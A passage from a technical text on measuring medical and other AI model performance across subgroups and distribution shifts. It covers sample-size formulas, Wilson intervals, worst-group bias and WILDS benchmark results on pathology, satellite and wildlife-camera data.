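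Regulatory approval doesn't fill this gap. According to Walston and colleagues, clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or a European CE mark indicates that a product performs adequately for its intended use, but not that it is safe and unbiased for particular groups. Manufacturers also don't have to publish the evidence they submit. The EU AI Act sets further requirements for high-risk medical AI. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) lists data governance, robustness, human oversight and monitoring after sale among them, but no minimum score for any group. AuntMinnieEurope, a radiology news site, reports that the Act does not require hospitals to audit every system by sex.

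### How many patients a comparison by sex needs

Even a study that reports results for both sexes may have too few patients to compare them. Walston and colleagues checked this for products that detect tuberculosis, where the World Health Organization recommends a sensitivity of about 90%. They calculated how many patients with tuberculosis a dataset needs of each sex for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a sensitivity of 95% and one of 85%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

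n = [1.96 √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 √(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.15)]² / (0.95 − 0.85)² ≈ 139.9

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. Walston and colleagues conclude that a dataset needs 1,399 people of each sex if 10% of the people tested have tuberculosis. One study with that prevalence had 1,232 people in total.

By this standard, 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets (67%) were too small to analyse by sex. The number of patients with tuberculosis matters more than the size of the dataset. One dataset of 5,887 people was far too small because only about 0.3% of them had tuberculosis, and at that rate it would have needed more than 51,000 people of each sex. The standard is also lenient, because it only requires enough data to detect a gap of ten points. Detecting a gap of five points, between 92.5% and 87.5%, takes about 563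 patients with tuberculosis of each sex, four times as many as a ten-point gap. A small dataset can still be useful if its results by sex are public, since other researchers can combine them with results from elsewhere.

Walston and colleagues call their calculation the Wilson confidence interval formula, but it is the usual sample-size formula for comparing two proportions. The Wilson interval itself, which dates from 1927, is the range of true scores that are compatible with an observed score. If a system gets a share p̂ of n cases right, the 95% interval contains every true score p for which

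|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation whose two solutions are the ends of the interval. With z = 1.96, they are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 cases right. The centre of the interval is (0.9 + 0.0192)/1.0384 = 88.52%, and the half-width is 1.96 × √(0.0009 + 0.000096)/1.0384 = 5.96 points, so the interval runs from 82.6% to 94.5%. It extends further below 90% than above because results vary more when the true score is lower.

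A common shortcut for a 95% confidence interval is the observed score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the typical size of chance variation in the score. The shortcut fails near 100%. For 10 correct cases out of 10, it gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%. A tuberculosis dataset that only just meets the standard of Walston and colleagues also leaves some uncertainty. If a product flags 125 of 139 sick women, the Wilson interval for its sensitivity is 83.8% to 93.9%.

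### Why the lowest of many noisy scores is too low

A search for the worst group usually involves many more groups than the two in a comparison by sex, and the lowest of many noisy scores tends to be lower than any group's true score.

Suppose there are 20 groups of 100 cases, and a system is truly 90% accurate on each of them. The standard error of each measured score is √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 3 points. Some groups will score above 90% by luck and others below, and the minimum picks out the unluckiest. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for how far the most extreme of n normally distributed values lies from the mean, in standard deviations:

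expected distance ≈ (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

Suppose a model is 90% accurate in each of 20 groups, and the tester has 100 cases per group. Each group's measured accuracy then has a standard error of 3 points. Under a normal approximation, the expected minimum of the 20 measurements is 1.87 standard errors below the true accuracy, or 90 − 1.87 × 3 = 84.4%. An exact calculation with whole numbers of correct cases gives 84.1%. The tester would therefore usually report a gap of more than five points when the true gap is zero. The average over all 2,000 cases has no such bias, and its standard error is 0.7 points.

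The next table gives the expected minimum, from the normal approximation, when every group is truly at 90%.

| Number of groups | 100 cases each | 400 cases each | 2,500 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.3 | 89.2 | 89.7 |
| 5 | 86.5 | 88.3 | 89.3 |
| 20 | 84.4 | 87.2 | 88.9 |
| 100 | 82.5 | 86.2 | 88.5 |

Quadrupling the size of the groups halves the bias. Adding groups of the same size increases the bias slowly, but a tester with a fixed dataset can only add groups by making every group smaller. With 2,000 cases, the expected minimum is 88.3% for five groups of 400 and about 73% for 80 groups of 25.

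The bias is always downward, because the measured minimum can never be higher than the measured score of the truly worst group. It is largest when the groups' true scores are close together. If one group is at 40% and the rest are at 90%, chance almost never changes which group comes last, and the measured minimum is about right.

Noise also exaggerates measures of the gap between groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show this for several common measures. For the variance of the group scores, they derive the exact excess:

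expected measured variance = true variance + average of the groups' squared standard errors

In the example, the true variance is 0 and the expected measured variance is 9, so a tester can correct the measure by subtracting 9. Testers often get an interval for such a measure by bootstrapping, or resampling their own data many times. Lum and colleagues found that resampling adds a second layer of noise, so their method corrects twice. When they applied it to a standard dataset on people's incomes, differences between groups that had been statistically significant no longer were.

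### More groups, and a steadier way to choose models

*Stylized Meta-Album* includes an experiment on increasing the number of groups. The researchers took 12 image collections, each with 20 classes of subject, and used software to redraw the images in 20 visual styles, such as clouds or Fauvist painting. A group is one class in one style. Each test used K classes and K styles, giving K² groups, with K ranging from 2 to 12. Each class appeared mostly in one style during training, and in the main comparison the researchers kept only 10% of the images in the other styles.

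On the collections of textures and aircraft, worst-group accuracy dropped to zero or close to it as K increased. In several collections, average accuracy stayed fairly high while worst-group accuracy approached zero. Chance explains only part of the drop, because a larger K also gives the model more classes to tell apart. The drop was also uneven. In a follow-up experiment on the aircraft images, worst-group accuracy was 53% with 4 groups, 69% with 16 and 21% with 64.

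The researchers also give a formula for the expected minimum: the mean minus √(2 ln K²) standard deviations. For 20 groups, this gives a drop of 2.45 standard deviations, compared with the 1.87 above, so the formula overstates the effect of chance.

A noisy minimum is also a poor guide for choosing between versions of a model, since one version may have the best worst-group score by chance. The follow-up experiment compared choosing the training settings with the highest average accuracy, the highest worst-group accuracy, or the highest mean accuracy over the three worst groups, all measured on validation data separate from the training and test data. The researchers then measured worst-group accuracy on the test data. The training method discards data until all the groups are the same size. The table shows the results for 64 groups, averaged over 50 runs.

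| Images | Chosen by average | Chosen by worst group | Chosen by three worst groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 19.8 | 21.5 | 22.7 |
| Birds | 85.3 | 84.2 | 94.2 |
| Dogs | 31.2 | 34.9 | 34.3 |
| Plants | 64.3 | 59.5 | 66.9 |
| Aerial views | 56.9 | 55.5 | 59.1 |
| Textures | 5.4 | 4.3 | 6.6 |

Choosing by the three worst groups gave the best result on five of the six collections. Choosing by the worst group did worse than choosing by the average on four of them, even though worst-group accuracy was the goal. Birds and plants were the only collections where the three-worst rule beat the worst-group rule by much more than the variation between runs. With 16 groups, the three-worst rule came first on just two of the six.

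The mean accuracy of the three worst groups varies less than the minimum, but it is still biased downward. In the example of 20 groups that all have a true accuracy of 90%, its expected value is about 85.6%. It is therefore more useful to a developer comparing models than to a hospital that wants to know how low a product's accuracy goes.

### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to report an interval for each group, but ordinary intervals are misleading for a group picked because it scored worst. In the example, the product will typically get about 84 of 100 cases right in its lowest-scoring group. The Wilson interval for that score is 75.6% to 89.9%, which excludes the true score of 90%. A 95% interval misses the true score 5% of the time, so with 20 groups the chance that at least one interval misses is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

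The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the 5% error rate by the number of groups. For 20 groups, each interval must then have a confidence level of 99.75%. The interval for 84 out of 100 widens to between 70.2% and 92.1%, which includes the true score but is too wide to be much use to a hospital. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) describes another way to get bounds on the groups' disparities that hold for all groups at once. It can give useful bounds for groups of many sizes, in exchange for looser bounds for the largest ones.

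*meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) is free software that calculates Wilson intervals and corrects for the number of tests. It compares each group with a contrasting group, such as women under 25 with men aged 25 or over, which takes 20 tests for 20 groups instead of the 190 needed to compare every pair. On photographs of skin lesions, it found significant differences in accuracy between groups. Intervals alone cannot show the cause of such differences, but the area under the ROC curve did not differ significantly, which suggests that they came mainly from how common cancer was in each group.

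The software also lets the user ignore groups below a chosen size. Lum and colleagues warn that this can further marginalise already marginalised people, because nobody then checks how well the model serves them. Small groups remain a problem even in large datasets. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) used records of more than 250,000 critical-care admissions to study how often two models disagree about the same patients. Among the heart patients, a smaller group also defined by age had high estimated disagreement, but the estimate was too uncertain for the group to count as a priority.

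Testers can also name the groups before they see any results, which limits the number of comparisons and stops them from highlighting whichever group looks worst. According to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, the MIT Critical Data team has proposed trials after clearance with at least 2,000 patients and subgroup analyses planned in advance. If 10% of patients had the disease, a 2,000-patient trial would include about 100 sick patients of each sex, fewer than the 139 that Walston and colleagues require. Planned analyses also miss weaknesses nobody thought to look for.

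Bissoto and colleagues searched for such weaknesses in a model that detects an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. An algorithm sorted 22,263 images into 15 groups, using image features and the model's own predictions. The researchers then assigned 22,281 other images to the same groups and measured accuracy. The lowest accuracy was 61%, compared with 80% for the worst of the groups they defined by recorded traits such as age, sex or another illness. In the 61% group, the model flagged almost everyone, so it caught 98% of sick patients but cleared only 2% of healthy ones. Because the algorithm used the model's predictions to form the groups, it was likely to put flagged patients together. The result reveals a real weakness but doesn't identify a kind of patient a doctor could recognise in advance.

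Using separate data to find a group and to score it removes the bias from picking an unlucky group. *Decision Theoretic Subgroup Detection With Bayesian Machine Learning* (2025) tests this in simulations of medical trials, where the aim is to find the patients whom a treatment helps most. Methods that chose groups using 1,000 people and measured the effect on 500 others produced 95% intervals that contained the true effect at least 95% of the time. Some, but not all, methods that used the same people for both steps did poorly.

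Splitting the data can overstate the worst group's score. In a variation on the earlier example, suppose that 19 groups are truly at 90% and one is at 80%, and that the tester uses half of each group's 100 cases to find the worst group. With only 50 cases per group, the tester picks the right one about 60% of the time and otherwise picks a group at 90%. The score on the other half therefore averages about 84%, four points too high, while the ordinary minimum over all 100 cases averages 79.6%, which is almost right. When all 20 groups are truly at 90%, splitting gives the correct average of 90% and the ordinary minimum averages 84.1%. Reporting both figures is informative because splitting tends to err high and the ordinary minimum tends to err low.

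For very small groups, researchers can pool information across groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) uses regression to do this. In its diabetes example, almost half of the groups formed by combining attributes had fewer than 25 cases. *Model-based metrics* (2021) instead models how a system's risk scores are distributed, and reports more accurate estimates for small patient groups than calculations from each group alone.

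Pooling reduces noise but can introduce bias. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) splits the expected squared error of each group's estimate into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Pooling is designed to minimise the estimation error averaged over all groups, so it can improve the estimates on average while making the estimate for one unusual group worse. In a simple version, each group's score moves toward the overall average, and the noisiest scores move furthest. Suppose the average is 90%, the groups' true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and a group of 25 cases scores 60%. The standard error for 25 cases at 90% is 6 points, so the group's own score gets a weight of 25/(25 + 36) = 41%. The pooled estimate is 90 − 0.41 × 30, or about 78%. If the low score was due to chance, 78% is closer to the truth. If the system does fail on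 40% of those patients, the pooled estimate understates the 30-point shortfall by about 18 points.

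## Tumour slides from a new hospital and satellite images from later years

When groups of patients are small, the worst group's score can be low by chance. A score can also drop because the training data did not cover the place or year in which the model is used, and testing more cases won't remove that drop. WILDS, a 2021 collection of ten datasets, includes examples of both a new place and later years. In Camelyon17, the model looks for tumours in tissue from a hospital that contributed no training data. In Functional Map of the World (FMoW), it identifies buildings and land use in satellite images taken years after its training images.

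For WILDS, Koh and colleagues looked for datasets that matter in a real application and have training data from several labelled environments that a training method can learn from. Because they also required a large drop in performance between the training and test environments, nobody can use WILDS to estimate how common large drops are. The Stanford AI Lab, where much of the team worked, described the datasets they left out, including some on driving, policing and biology. *A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts* reports that models for driving scenes lost little accuracy between day and night if the training set was varied enough.

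Models performed very unevenly across racial groups and locations on the policing data, which covers pedestrians whom New York police stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon. When Koh and colleagues trained models specifically on the groups and places with the worst results, the disparities did not shrink. They concluded that a shift between training and test data was not the cause, and that the records for those groups were probably noisier, perhaps because of biased policing.

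### A fifth hospital

Before a pathologist examines tissue, a laboratory slices it thinly and dyes it so that the cells stand out. A scanner can then turn the slide into a digital image. The Camelyon17 slides show lymph nodes from patients whose breast cancer may have spread. WILDS uses 50 of these slides, ten from each of five hospitals in the Netherlands. Koh and colleagues cut the slides into small square patches, and the task is to decide whether the middle of a patch contains any tumour. Half the patches do, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

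The training data were 302,436 patches from three hospitals. Koh and colleagues used patches from a fourth hospital to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and tested on 85,054 patches from a fifth. They trained a standard image network, DenseNet-121, ten times from different random starting points. Average accuracy was 93.2% on other patches from the three training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. The error rate at the fifth hospital was more than four times the rate at the training hospitals. It also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

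The 93.2% is a generous baseline because those patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches. Neighbouring patches overlap, so the model had already trained on nearby tissue. Some of the 22.9-point drop may come from the change of slides rather than the change of hospital.

Much of the difference between hospitals is colour. Laboratories differ in dyeing procedure, batch of dye and tissue thickness, and scanners differ in colour response, resolution and compression. A model can rely on shades that go with tumour at the three training hospitals but not at the test hospital. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work that identified dyeing as the main source of variation between hospitals in similar data. That work closed the gap between hospitals on a related dataset by randomly altering the colours of the training images, which stops a model from relying on exact shades. WILDS therefore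 has two leaderboards for Camelyon17. One is for general-purpose methods, which must train from scratch without colour-specific techniques, and the other allows both colour techniques and pretrained networks.

### What one test hospital can establish

The 70.3% comes from one hospital, which Koh and colleagues chose for the test because its patches looked the most distinctive. It is therefore a poor estimate of how the model would do at a typical new hospital. It isn't a lower limit either, because a sixth hospital could be worse. With a single test hospital, the mean and worst scores are equal, so the model falls on the diagonal of a plot of mean against worst score, however much its performance would vary across other hospitals.

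The standard deviation of 6.4 points measures how much the result changes when the same people retrain the same network on the same data, not how much hospitals differ. The 85,054 patches come from ten slides, patches from one slide look alike, and some slides contribute many more patches than others. Treating the patches as independent cases would therefore give a misleadingly small standard error of 0.16 points for a score of 70.3%.

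Accuracy at the fourth hospital was 14.6 points higher than at the fifth, which hints at the variation between hospitals. The fourth hospital had an advantage, though, because Koh and colleagues stopped training when accuracy there was highest. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) repeats the experiment with the same network and much the same training recipe, but selects the model using only data from the training hospitals. Accuracy was 96.6% in-distribution, and 78.7% and 67.3% at the two held-out hospitals.

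A tester with data from five hospitals can also rotate which ones are used for testing. *All Centers Are at most a Few Tokens Apart* (2025) reserves one Camelyon17 hospital for choosing settings and rotates the other four between training and testing, which gives a mean and a worst case. The paper's training method raised the worst-case F1 score, which combines precision with the share of tumours found, by up to 6.05%, and the mean by up to 3.08%. Rotation requires more training runs, and four hospitals from one country are still a small sample.

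### Africa after 2016

The satellite task has 62 categories of building and land use, such as shopping malls, road bridges and schools. Koh and colleagues trained on 76,863 images from before 2013 and tested on 22,108 images from 2016 onwards, taken at locations absent from the training set. They divided the world into five regions, all of which appear in both training and testing. The main score is accuracy in the worst region.

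In the paper's opening illustration, accuracy on later images is 55.3% for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa. In the detailed results, which average three training runs, the figures are 55.7% and 32.3%. The detailed results also include a test on images from the training years.

| Region | Images from before 2013 | Images from 2016 on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1 | 32.3 | −36.8 |
| Americas | 61.4 | 55.7 | −5.7 |
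| Asia | 58.9 | 55.4 | −3.5 |
| Europe | 58.4 | 55.6 | −2.8 |
| Oceania | 69.9 | 59.1 | −10.8 |
| All images | 59.7 | 53.0 | −6.7 |

Overall accuracy fell by less than seven points while accuracy in Africa fell by almost 37. Both can be true because overall accuracy weights each region by its share of the images. Every other region scored between 55.4% and 59.1%, so Africa must have supplied between about 10% and 23% of the later images for the average to be 53.0%.

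Africa was one of the two best regions on the older images. A developer who checked every region in 2013 would have found no problem in Africa and more reason to worry about Europe. The lowest score among known groups is a lower limit on later performance only while the data within each group stay the same, and here they changed.

Koh and colleagues could not fully explain the change. Africa has few training images, but so does Oceania, where the model did best. Compared with the other regions, Africa's mix of categories has far fewer recreational facilities and many more single homes, but the researchers found no similarly large change in the mix over time. They suggest that buildings in Africa may have changed more over the period. A new satellite sensor came into use in 2014, but accuracy declined gradually rather than dropping then. By 2017, the last year of the data, accuracy over all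 regions was down to 48.1%.

### Separating the shift from a harder test

As with the wheat photographs, a lower score in a new environment can reflect harder data as well as a shift, and comparing two models on the same test data separates the two. Write s(A → B) for the score of a model that trains on data from A and is then scored on data from B. Then

s(train → train) − s(train → test) = difficulty + shift

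difficulty = s(train → train) − s(test → test)

shift = s(test → test) − s(train → test)

Suppose a model scores 93% at its training hospitals and 70% at a new one, while a model trained at the new hospital scores 85% there. Of the 23-point drop, 8 points come from the new hospital's slides being harder and 15 from the shift between hospitals.

The left-hand side is the train-to-train comparison. It is the easiest to run, because it uses one model for both scores and needs only some spare data from the training environments. But it cannot separate the two terms. It works well when there are many environments and the test environments are chosen at random, as with the hundreds of wildlife cameras in another WILDS dataset, because the training and test environments should then be about equally hard. Camelyon17 has one test hospital, chosen because its slides look different, so there is no reason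 to expect it to be as hard as the training hospitals.

The test-to-test comparison measures the shift term directly. The comparison is fair only if the second model has as many labelled examples from the new environment as the first had from the old ones. For Camelyon17, that means about 300,000 patches from a hospital that has 85,054, all already used for testing. A smaller training set would lower s(test → test) and make the shift look smaller than it is. Koh and colleagues did not use this comparison for any of the ten datasets.

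They usually compromised by using the mixed-to-test comparison, as they did for the wheat photographs. The tester moves some data from the new environment into the training set, ideally replacing an equal amount of old data, and tests on the rest of the new data. This requires some labels from the new environment and shrinks the test set. It is also likely to underestimate the effect of the shift, because the model trained on the mixed data has few examples from the new environment and must fit the old ones too.

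For Camelyon17, Koh and colleagues moved one randomly chosen slide from the fifth hospital, containing about 6% of that hospital's patches, into the training set. They then tested both models on the other nine slides. For the satellite images, they kept the size of the training set constant and took half of it from 2013–2018.

| Training data | Test data | Camelyon17 accuracy | Satellite accuracy, worst region |
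|---|---|---|---|
| Old only | Old | 93.2 | 58.3 |
| Old and new | New | 82.9 | 48.6 |
| Old only | New | 71.0 | 32.3 |

Including one slide from the fifth hospital in the training data raised performance there by 11.9 points. The runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points for the mixed model, but over ten runs the difference is about three times its standard error. The remaining 10.3 points of the drop could come from harder slides, the generous baseline or having only one local slide to learn from. For the satellite images, the same calculation attributes 16.3 points to the shift and leaves 9.7 points unexplained.

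The satellite accuracies of 55.3% for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa come from one model on two sets of images, so part of the gap could exist because African images are harder to classify. The 48.6% and 32.3% come from two models tested on the same set of images, so that gap is evidence that newer training data would have helped. Each of these two figures is for the model's worst region, whichever region that is. For the model trained only on old data, the worst region is outside Africa in the top row and is Africa in the bottom row, so the 26-point drop between those rows is smaller than Africa's own drop.

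Training on both periods lowered average accuracy on the older images only slightly, from 59.7% to 59.0%, and raised it on the newer ones from 53.0% to 57.4%. One model could do reasonably well on both periods, so good scores elsewhere did not require the poor score in Africa.

### Three training methods that did not help

Newer data are not always available, and many researchers have tried to train models that work in new environments without them. Koh and colleagues tested three such methods, all of which require every training example to be labelled with its environment.

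CORAL and IRM (invariant risk minimisation) both add a penalty to ordinary training:

objective = average loss + λ × penalty

λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each method's penalty depends on the features, the numbers that the network computes from an image just before its final decision. CORAL penalises differences between hospitals in the means of the features and in how they vary together. A feature that mostly tracks the shade of the dye will have a different mean at each hospital, so CORAL discourages the network from using it. IRM penalises features for which the best final decision rule differs between hospitals. If a dark patch usually meant tumour at one hospital and healthy tissue at another, no single rule would be best at both, so IRM would push the network towards other features.

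Group DRO adds no penalty, and on Camelyon17 its groups are the training hospitals.

| Method | Three training hospitals | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital | Satellite, average after 2016 | Satellite, worst region after 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.2 | 84.9 | 70.3 | 53.0 | 32.3 |
| CORAL | 95.4 | 86.2 | 59.5 | 50.5 | 31.7 |
| IRM | 91.6 | 86.2 | 64.2 | 50.8 | 30.0 |
| Group DRO | 93.7 | 85.5 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 30.8 |

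None of the three beat ERM at the fifth hospital or on either satellite score. At the fifth hospital, the standard deviations across the ten runs were between 6.4 and 8.1 points, so Group DRO's 1.9-point deficit could easily be due to chance, but CORAL's 10.8-point deficit is more than three times its standard error.

CORAL did best at the training hospitals and tied for best at the fourth, then came last at the fifth. A developer with data from only four hospitals would have had good reason to choose it. Koh and colleagues saw the same problem among runs of a single method. Some runs did well at the fifth hospital, but nothing in the training or validation results reliably identified them.

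Another reason for the satellite results is that Koh and colleagues treated each year as an environment, so Group DRO optimised for the worst year, regardless of region. Defining the environments by region might not have helped, since the model did well on African images from the training years and Group DRO would probably have given them little extra weight. Group DRO did beat ERM on online comments, where the group the model did worst on was a minority in the training data.

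### Current models on unseen hospitals

Most pathology systems now start from a foundation model, a large network that has learned general features from many unlabelled images. Developers usually leave that network unchanged and train a small classifier on its features. This approach has removed most of the drop on Camelyon17. *HypCBC* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and colleagues, 2026) used DINOv2, which was pretrained on general images rather than pathology slides. With ordinary ERM on the three training hospitals, DINOv2 reached 94.0% accuracy at the fifth hospital (standard deviation 0.2 points over five runs).

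Di Salvo and colleagues give no score for the training hospitals, so the exact gap is unknown, but it is at most six points because no score can exceed 100%. The gap in 2021 was 22.9 points. Accuracy was also higher at the fifth hospital than at the fourth, where it was 91.2%, so which hospital is worst depends partly on the model.

The choice of training method still mattered little. At the fifth hospital, CORAL scored 94.0%, IRM 93.8%, Group DRO 94.3% and Di Salvo and colleagues' method 94.2%. Nearly all the improvement since 2021 came with the pretrained network. The 2026 repetition showed that the 2021 network still fails when trained from scratch, so the test has not become easier.

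Labelling small patches yes or no is among the simpler tasks in pathology. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) tested DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, on the harder task of classifying whole slides. The classifiers were trained on Camelyon16, an earlier collection, and tested on Camelyon17. DINOv3 did much worse than UNI and CONCH, two networks pretrained on pathology images.

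Pretraining on pathology images has not made models indifferent to where a slide comes from. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) found weaknesses in all 20 of the models it tested. Its robustness index starts from each image's nearest neighbours, the images with the most similar features:

robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

SO counts neighbours with the same tissue class from another hospital, and OS counts neighbours with a different class from the same hospital. An index of 0.47 means that slightly more of these neighbours share an image's hospital than share its tissue class.

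That was the average index for a model called Phikon-v2 before developers tried to correct the model with SPECTRA, a method described in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026). SPECTRA uses slides of 46 types of tissue that a laboratory stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven scanners. It trains the model further to make the features of the same spot under two combinations of stain and scanner more similar, and the features of different spots less similar. Across seven models, the index ranged from 0.47 to 0.86 before this training and from 0.84 to 0.91 after it.

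The developers used the same index to decide which version of each model to keep, so the increase probably overstates the improvement somewhat. They also ran a separate test with two scanners and three stains that they had left out of the training, though the spots of tissue were the same. Each model had to find the matching spot among 256 candidates. Before the extra training, the models succeeded 75–98% of the time across scanners and 56–83% of the time across stains. Afterwards, they succeeded more than 99% of the time across scanners and 88–93% of the time across stains. However, on one of the three datasets behind the index, neighbouring images became slightly less likely to show the same class of tissue for all seven models, and several models became less well calibrated on other tasks.

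### The same slide on five scanners

Scanners can be compared more cleanly than hospitals, because a laboratory can scan the same slide several times. Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, scanned 384 breast cancer slides from a Stockholm hospital on five scanners. Since the patients and tissue are identical, the difficulty term reflects only the scanner's effect on the image. They compared 13 pathology models and an older network trained on ordinary photographs, using classifiers trained on a separate American collection.

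The area under the ROC curve stayed largely the same across scanners, but calibration varied. Suppose a hospital sends patients for further tests when a model estimates their risk at above 50%, and a new scanner raises every estimate by ten percentage points. The ranking of patients is unchanged, so the area under the curve is too, yet everyone whose estimate was between 40% and 50% now crosses the threshold. A score based only on rankings would miss this failure, whether it was averaged over scanners or taken from the worst one. None of the models was reliably robust, and larger or newer models were no more robust than the others.

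Changing the scanner made less difference in *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025), which scanned the same prostate slides from a Middle Eastern group of patients on three scanners. Most slides received the same cancer grade on all three, and most disagreements were by a single grade. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, average agreement between scanners was 0.905 for a system built on UNI and 0.929 for one built on Virchow2. The two studies are compatible, because a small change in a probability alters the grade only when the case is close to the boundary between two grades.

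Classifiers can fail badly on rarer and subtler diagnoses at a new hospital. *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (2026) tested whether classifiers built on four current models could tell a benign overgrowth of cells in the breast from an atypical one, which doctors treat as a warning sign. At an outside hospital, the area under the ROC curve was between 0.21 and 0.41, where random guessing gives 0.5, so the classifiers tended to rate the benign slides as more suspicious than the atypical ones. The size of the failure is very uncertain, because the hospital had only 19 such slides and the 95% interval includes 0.5 for two of the four models.

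Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, found similarly mixed results for twelve pathology models. The models were generally more robust than older image networks and performed better on new data, but they still lost accuracy, and varied more, when the test images were unlike the training images. Mid-sized models did about as well as the largest, so scale alone is unlikely to close the remaining gap.

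The progress in pathology is weak evidence about satellite images. Slides from different hospitals differ mainly in colour, which a network trained on many kinds of image can learn to discount. A satellite model in Africa also faces new kinds of buildings and a different mix of categories, and a better image network may not fix those problems. The 2021 score of 32.3% is for a DenseNet-121 and should not be taken as an estimate for a current model. According to the WILDS website, a later update added unlabelled images but left the labelled data and the scoring unchanged, so a current model's worst-region accuracy on the test can be compared with the 2021 figure.

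## Wildlife cameras: new devices, and failures inside a held-out average

Biologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, which stay in one place and take a photograph when something moves in front of them. Each camera has its own angle, light and background, and different animals pass it, so each camera is a separate environment. iWildCam, another of the WILDS datasets, has 203,029 photographs from 323 cameras. The model has to identify the species in each photograph, if there is one, from 182 labels. Koh and colleagues trained on about 130,000 photographs from 243 cameras, used 32 others for validation, and tested on the remaining 48. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses the dataset to test a way to keep a model's stated uncertainty accurate when the cameras change.

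### Macro F1

Common species appear in far more photographs than rare ones, so a model can reach high accuracy without recognising any rare animal. The main score for iWildCam is therefore macro F1, which gives every species the same weight. For one species, let TP be the number of photographs the model correctly labels as that species, FP the number it wrongly labels as that species, and FN the number of photographs of that species to which it gives another label. Then

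F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

and macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over the species.

Suppose a test has 900 photographs of deer, 80 of foxes and 20 of ocelots. The model labels 880 deer correctly and calls the other 20 foxes. It gets 60 foxes right and calls the other 20 deer. It calls every ocelot a deer. Its accuracy is 94%, but the F1 scores are 96.7% for deer, 75% for foxes and zero for ocelots, so macro F1 is 57%. If the model recognised half of the ocelots, accuracy would rise by one point and macro F1 by 22. Macro F1 is also noisy for this reason, since ten photographs of a rare animal can change it a lot.

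The next table gives the scores of the standard model, averaged over three training runs.

| Test photographs | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training cameras | 75.7 | 47.0 |
| 32 validation cameras | 62.7 | 37.4 |
| 48 test cameras | 71.6 | 31.0 |

Accuracy fell by 4.1 points from the training cameras to the test cameras, while macro F1 fell by 16. Most of the loss was therefore on species that appear in few of the photographs. But macro F1 pools the photographs from all 48 cameras, so a camera at which the model fails completely can go unnoticed.

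### Validation cameras as a guide to test cameras

Accuracy is lower on the new validation cameras than on the new test cameras, but macro F1 is higher. Tuning a model on the validation cameras may therefore not improve its performance on the test cameras.

*Improving Baselines in the Wild* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2021) found that an accuracy gain on the validation cameras did not carry over to the test cameras. It compared two versions of a model saved during training, one chosen for its accuracy on the validation cameras and the other for its macro F1 there. The first was more accurate on the validation cameras (66.6% against 64.1%), but the two were about equal on the test cameras (68.6% and 69.0%). The comparison rests on three training runs, so it is thin evidence by itself. The satellite images gave a weaker sign of the same problem. A version with a better worst-region score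 than the official baseline in validation (50.2% against 48.9%) did slightly worse in the test (31.4% against 32.3%). Irie and colleagues point out that validation and test cameras are also out-of-distribution relative to each other, so there is no reason to expect gains on one set to carry over to the other.

At half of the 323 cameras, the photographs cover fewer than 5 of the 182 labels, and no camera's photographs cover more than 24. A model can therefore do well at the training cameras partly by recognising the place. For example, if a rock face appears only behind two species, a model that recognises it can narrow the answer to those two. That knowledge is useless or misleading at a new camera.

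The same imbalance may explain why training methods that use camera labels have not helped consistently. When the cameras photograph different animals, a penalty on differences between cameras, such as CORAL's, can remove information about the animals as well as the background. Irie and colleagues suggest a possible link of this kind but say it needs further analysis.

### Accuracy on the line

If scores at new cameras are a poor guide to scores at other new cameras, a developer might rely on the score at the training cameras instead. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found some support for this in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and tested each on data like its training data and on data from a different source. On many datasets, plotting one score against the other gave points close to a single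 line, so models with higher in-distribution accuracy also had higher out-of-distribution accuracy, whatever their design, settings or amount of training data.

The line is straight only after a change of scale, called the probit transform. It replaces each accuracy with the number of standard deviations at which a normal distribution reaches that share, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. With Φ for the normal distribution's cumulative function, the relation is

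Φ⁻¹(out-of-distribution accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + offset

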